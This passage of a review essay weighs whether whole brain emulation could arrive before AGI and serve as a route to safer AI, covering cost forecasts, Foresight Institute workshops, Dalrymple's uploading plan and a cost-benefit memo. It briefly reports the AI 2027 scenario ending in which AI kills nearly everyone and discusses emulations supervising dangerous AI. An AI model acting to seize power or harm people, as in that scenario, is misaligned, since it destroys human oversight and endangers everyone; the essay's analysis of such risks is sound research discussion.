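At $1 per neuron, mapping a human connectome would be very expensive but no longer impossible. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165 in almost four decades, and the projection requires it to fall by another factor of 100 in about five years. Most of that would have to come from automating proofreading, the slow work of correcting mistakes in the computer's tracing of each neuron. Google's PATHFINDER software reportedly reduces this work by a factor of about 80, so the projection isn't absurd. But costs for very small animals may be a poor guide to costs for people, since even mouse neurons are larger and more branched than theirs, and proofreading one still costs about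 $1,000.

A connectome is also only part of an emulation. Schons's optimistic estimate is a fly or fish emulation within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human version could easily take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. The Allen Institute (2026), a research organisation where one of the report's co-authors works, also estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

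Schons's date of the late 2040s is close to the AI panel's median of 2050, but the two aren't directly comparable, because his assumes that things go well and the panel's is a middle estimate. He also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories. That would fall well short of one of Hanson's ems, which are valuable as workers because of what a specific person has already learned.

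AI also has far more resources than brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Worldwide funding for basic neuroscience has averaged about $0.5 billion a year, according to the summary, while OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was fifty times that in February 2026.

AI has progressed quickly, while nobody has yet produced a complete working emulation of a worm. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% reliability. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected roughly that level by the end of the year. By December, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

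### Emulation after AGI

If AI comes first, it might make emulation possible soon afterwards, though the timing is much less clear. In 2020, Byrnes expected AI to come first and hoped that safe AGI would help people work out how to upload minds.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company announces AGI in July 2027 and has AI far better than humans at every mental task by that December. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025) reports that the scenario's technology forecasts list brain uploading as "emerging" in April 2028 and existing by October. In one ending, quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 and robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when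 they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

In that scenario, uploading would arrive about 15 months after AGI. But the 76 forecasters on Aldred's question gave uploading only a 1% chance of arriving within five years of AGI. A similar group gave widely available treatments for radical life extension a 65% chance in the same period, so the low forecast for uploading was not just pessimism about technology in general.

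Much of this disagreement is probably about how quickly AI could expand physical industry. Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation much, because the work involves long chains of laboratory steps whose timing depends on chemistry and physics. Some of those steps can run in parallel, though. He cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes five years. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so the same method would need 20,000 microscopes for five years, or 100,000 for one. Newer methods should need far fewer. An AI that could build factories at the speed *AI 2027* describes might be able to build enough microscopes, but one that only matched professionals at office work would have to wait for people to build them.

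The 1% is also hard to reconcile with the 25% chance of emulation by the end of 2041. They could both be right if AGI arrives very soon and emulation follows more than five years later but before the end of 2041, but it seems more likely that two small groups of forecasters disagreed. Neither number is strong evidence of how long the delay will be.

Even a short delay would be a problem for the economy Hanson described, because ems would enter a market where AI already did much of the work. On Metaculus, the median estimate from 41 forecasters was that the first emulation would cost about $7,620 per hour of experienced time, with a range from $138 to $381,000. At $138 an hour, an em could compete with expensive professionals, but at the median price it would cost far more than AI that met the panel's limit of five times the cost of human labour. Hanson's bets would then depend on how quickly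 the price of running an em fell.

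## Brain emulation as a route to safer AI

Some AI safety researchers concluded that emulation matters more if AI will probably arrive first. Nobody knows how to ensure that a powerful AI has human values, but a copy of a human brain should have them from the start. These researchers began asking whether a determined effort could make emulation come sooner, instead of whether it would come first. Speeding up emulation for this reason is an example of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

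The idea is older than large language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulations could be a useful stepping stone to AGI. She didn't expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. But the emulated researchers could also use their speed to make AGI safe. If the leader in an arms race were four years ahead and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, it would have four thousand years of research time. Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since better computers, brain imaging and neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI too.

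### The 2023 workshop

In May 2023, the Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers together near Oxford for two days to reconsider the question. Many people had recently moved their AGI forecasts earlier, which made a safe alternative more valuable but left less time to build one.

According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy can work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and the faster progress does not create other risks or ethical problems. The closer AGI is, the more the effort has to speed up emulation.

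The participants heard talks, including one by Hanson on the economics of ems, and then voted on project proposals. The winning projects were a comparison of brain-scanning methods, which received $3,000, a plan to upload the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, which received $2,000, and a map of the ways brain-computer interfaces might help with AI safety, which received $1,000. These grants could pay for a survey or a plan but not for the research. The team with the $2,000 grant estimated that its experiments would cost at least $550,000.

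Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, was the most optimistic speaker and discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought a project could scan every synapse (connection between neurons) in a human brain within a year for under $100 million. Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, might then learn the brain's "structural language" much as they had learned English.

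McIntyre's budget works out to about a tenth of a cent per neuron, while recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. His five-year schedule ends in 2028, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. He recommended trying smaller brains first, but that work alone now seems likely to take longer than he allowed for the whole project.

### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, gave a more detailed plan in a talk about uploading if AI is ten years away. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Put together from the workshop report and a later discussion, it goes roughly like this:

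1. Technicians preserve a brain, slice it and swell the pieces in a gel to about eleven times their original length, width and height. This technique, expansion microscopy, lets ordinary light microscopes see very small structures.
2. They attach fluorescent labels to important proteins in the cell membranes, and a huge number of microscopes photograph the pieces in parallel.
3. Other researchers record activity in living slices of human brain and in organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They then scan the same tissue, so that they have both its structure and its activity.
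4. An AI system learns from these pairs how to turn a scan into equations that predict what the neurons will do.
5. Engineers apply the equations to the scan of the whole brain and run the result on computers that can handle its dense connections.

Sandberg, Dalrymple, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and a LessWrong user called jacobjacob examined the plan in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). (Dalrymple is known online as davidad.)

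The dialogue starts with an argument about how much of the brain a scan can ignore. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals don't have time to drift much farther than across a synapse, so the rest of the fast signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so a scan can concentrate on membranes and synapses. But it has to show more than their shape, because membranes contain many kinds of protein that respond to signals differently. Dalrymple guessed that dozens of these differences matter.

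He worried most about labelling that many proteins. A laboratory could apply one set of labels, wash it out and apply the next, but repeated washing might damage the tissue. It could also join several dyes into a multicoloured tag, if the chemistry works. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glial cells would be.

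Byrnes argues that it would also be hard to find out why a model fails. A bad model can still fit the data if it has enough adjustable parameters. Organoids would allow many quick tests, but an organoid has no behavior, so researchers couldn't check whether its copy retains a learned skill, as they could with a worm.

Scanning a human brain would also be extremely expensive. A brain takes up about 1.4 litres and would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres when expanded for imaging. Scanning all of it in ten years would take about 600,000 light-sheet microscopes at current speeds. At $200,000 each, the microscopes would cost $120 billion, not including research and staff.

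X-rays from particle accelerators called synchrotrons could do the imaging for about $3 billion, assuming a tenfold improvement in speed. But X-rays can distinguish only a few kinds of label, so this cheaper method would work only if researchers could tell from a neuron's shape which proteins it contains. To find out whether they can, they would have to label a lot of tissue the slow way.

Probably the most serious objection readers raised is that a model of only the brain's fast electrical signals would leave out learning and hard thinking, which take minutes or weeks and physically change the brain. One participant suggested that a frozen copy of a maths olympiad medallist might still do well in the exam, which GPT-4 couldn't. That would be less useful now that newer AI models can solve olympiad problems.

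Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if large problems can be split into many short tasks, but he doubted that even uploads with working memories would save the world. Partly because of this doubt, he had given up on uploading within months, although he had the most concrete plan for it.

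### Lo-fi emulation

Another group at the 2023 workshop wanted to avoid most of the neuroscience. Its members proposed a lo-fi emulation, a model trained to reproduce one animal's behaviour from recordings and limited brain data. For about $10 million, they would film and record a mouse throughout its life and train an artificial neural network to act as its "virtual twin". They would then scan the mouse's connectome to check whether the twin worked in an equivalent way, and compare how the mouse and the twin responded to new tasks.

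The proposal came sixth of eight in the vote but has had more influence than that ranking suggests. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that Foresight was launching a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation. Foresight had also given a grant to Catalin Mitelut, who wanted to record rodents' brains and behaviour and predict both with the methods behind language models.

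Lo-fi emulation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand every cell type. But it weakens the main reason to expect an emulation to have human values. A detailed copy should behave like a person in new situations because it works like a person inside. A model trained to imitate someone could match the recordings of that person and still act quite differently in situations the recordings didn't cover. In the 2023 dialogue, Thiergart had the same worry about models trained to predict brain activity. A lo-fi emulation would therefore need much of the same safety testing as any other AI.

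### From emulation to neurotechnology

By the May 2024 workshop in Berkeley, the group had grown to about sixty people and the subject had widened. Brain-computer interfaces, which record from or stimulate a living brain, now had a separate working group. The participants made rough estimates for four approaches:

| Approach | Aim | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | A digital human brain built from detailed biological data | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
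| Lo-fi emulation | A model built from recordings and partial brain data | $20 million for a mouse, $1–2 billion for a human | 4 years for a mouse, 7 for a human |
| Brain-computer interfaces | People who can use AI better or keep up with it | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | AI with traits such as empathy, based on neuroscience | $1 million | 3 years |

These numbers are very uncertain. The lo-fi working group itself thought a comprehensive human model could take 20 years, almost three times the estimate in the table.

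Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) continued in the same direction. Its participants in San Francisco included staff from the brain-implant companies Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics, and its stated aims included tools to help people "collaborate or compete with AI systems". Brain interfaces can help patients long before anyone can emulate a brain, so they have customers and investors that emulation doesn't. An implant might make a person more capable, but it doesn't produce a digital mind with human values.

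The direct results of the 2023 grants are hard to trace. By 2024, Logan Collins, who had presented the X-ray method, had written a preprint with colleagues that compared ways to image whole brains. By then, Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation also had a platform for testing emulation methods on systems whose workings are already known. The preprint and the platform match the subjects of winning projects, but Rao doesn't attribute either to the grants.

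The workshop had also promised a successor to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap by the 2024 meeting. At that meeting, a working group was still planning it and expected to need a few more months. Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* (2025) lists a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap". A different team, Zanichelli and colleagues, eventually did much of the same work between November 2024 and January 2026, with Foresight among their funders and Sandberg among their contributors.

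The Foresight Institute's spending has grown a lot since the first grants. *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) advertised $5 million a year for neurotechnology that might make AI safer. Emulation remains a small field, though. In the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder (2026) estimated that total spending on it was probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year and argued against spending much more.

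### Partial emulations could help AI developers first

As Byrnes noted, other people could build AI from what emulation researchers discover. Even partial emulations, such as models of single circuits, might help them. The LessWrong essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concludes that the research does harm until it fully succeeds, and that it probably won't fully succeed. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, wants data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm", according to one of its neuroscientists.

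The obvious ways around this problem don't work very well. A secret project would have to be large and run for many years without leaks. An emulation that can't learn would give AI developers little, but it would be only about as useful as existing language models. If engineers used machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure, as in Dalrymple's fourth step, the resulting system might be more capable but less human.

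One commenter agreed with most of this but defended connectome mapping. The commenter mainly feared that someone would work out the learning algorithm of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Small studies have already examined the cortex closely, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about it. The map could reveal much more about the few thousand groups of neurons behind innate drives such as compassion. Developers can build AGI without understanding those groups, but understanding them might help someone give an AI good motives. Scientists characterise about ten of the groups a year, and at that pace they would need centuries to finish.

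This is a good argument for brain mapping, but it doesn't show that emulation is a route to safer AI. The commenter agreed that a project aiming at a true human emulation would probably produce dangerous knowledge before it achieved one.

A better reply is that AI developers may not need help from emulation research. djbinder estimated that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. But even a small harm could outweigh the benefits if emulation has almost no chance of arriving in time.

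### Emulations may cost too much to compete

At the 2023 workshop, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued that emulation must cost no more than AGI to succeed economically. He counted the costs of scanning a brain and running the copy, and compared the scanning costs with the cost of training an AGI.

djbinder later made a detailed estimate of the running costs. One emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100s, a powerful AI chip, mainly because the computer has to keep the state of every synapse in memory. That would cost $20,000–$80,000 an hour. At the middle estimate of $40,000 and a top speed of about five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's experience would cost $8,000. This is close to the Metaculus median of $7,620, and about forty times what djbinder assumes for a senior professional.

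The speed limit is also a problem for Salamon's argument. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives twenty years of research time instead of four thousand. Running more copies would help with work that people can divide up, but not with work that has to happen in order.

An advocate can reply that emulations don't have to compete for ordinary jobs. A government might pay $8,000 an hour for a few trusted emulated people to supervise a dangerous AI, and Cannell himself discussed costly uploads as an upfront investment in making AGI behave well. By djbinder's estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about fifty emulations. The price might also fall. By one estimate, matching the brain's abilities takes about a thousand times less computing than simulating its biology. If researchers found a way to compress an emulation that far, the price would be roughly $40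 an hour.

That reply works only if emulations deserve more trust than AI, which djbinder doubts. Common drugs and small genetic differences change how people think, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be "effectively drunk or insane". Developers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. Even a perfect emulation of a decent person might behave badly when it could be copied, paused or edited. Compressing the emulation would add another source of error.

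### Emulations may arrive too late, or help too little

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so emulation is very unlikely to come first. Like Schons, djbinder thinks AI would still have to wait for slow laboratory work:

| Step after AGI | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

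Most of these steps have to happen in order. By the memo's estimate, they would take about six months in total if nearly everything worked the first time, and could easily take more than a year. AI would keep improving in the meantime, so emulations could make much difference only if governments had agreed to a global moratorium on more advanced AI and kept to it until the emulations were ready.

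The memo roughly estimates what money spent before AGI would achieve. If AGI is five years away, $100 million would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the earlier research. Those nine days matter only if the moratorium collapses during them. djbinder gave such a collapse a 0.3% chance, and gave a 1% chance to the situation in which emulations are useful and countries agree to a moratorium. In that situation, having emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

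Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. The memo expresses this as 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points) per billion dollars. Returns fall as spending rises, so the estimate is 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million investment and 0.05 for a $1 billion one.

The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Someone who thinks a useful moratorium is ten times as likely would get a value ten times as high. djbinder also concedes that a $10 million investment might be worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument for grants of the size Foresight gives, but not for the billions a human emulation would need.

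Advocates can also reply that AGI might be much further away than djbinder thinks. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI is especially likely to come this decade, while companies are scaling up so quickly. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, emulation would have more time to catch up, even without a moratorium. This is the best case for continuing the research, but it makes emulation a backup in case AI develops slowly, whereas the 2023 workshop wanted a response to AI developing quickly.

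Emulations might not solve the problem even if they arrived in time. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, one person thought today's alignment researchers could probably work out how to make AI safe if they had a hundred years. Another expected that after a hundred years they would choose a plausible but wrong answer and get everyone killed. At the top speed djbinder gives, emulations of these researchers would need twenty years to do a century of thinking, so the moratorium would have to last that long too.
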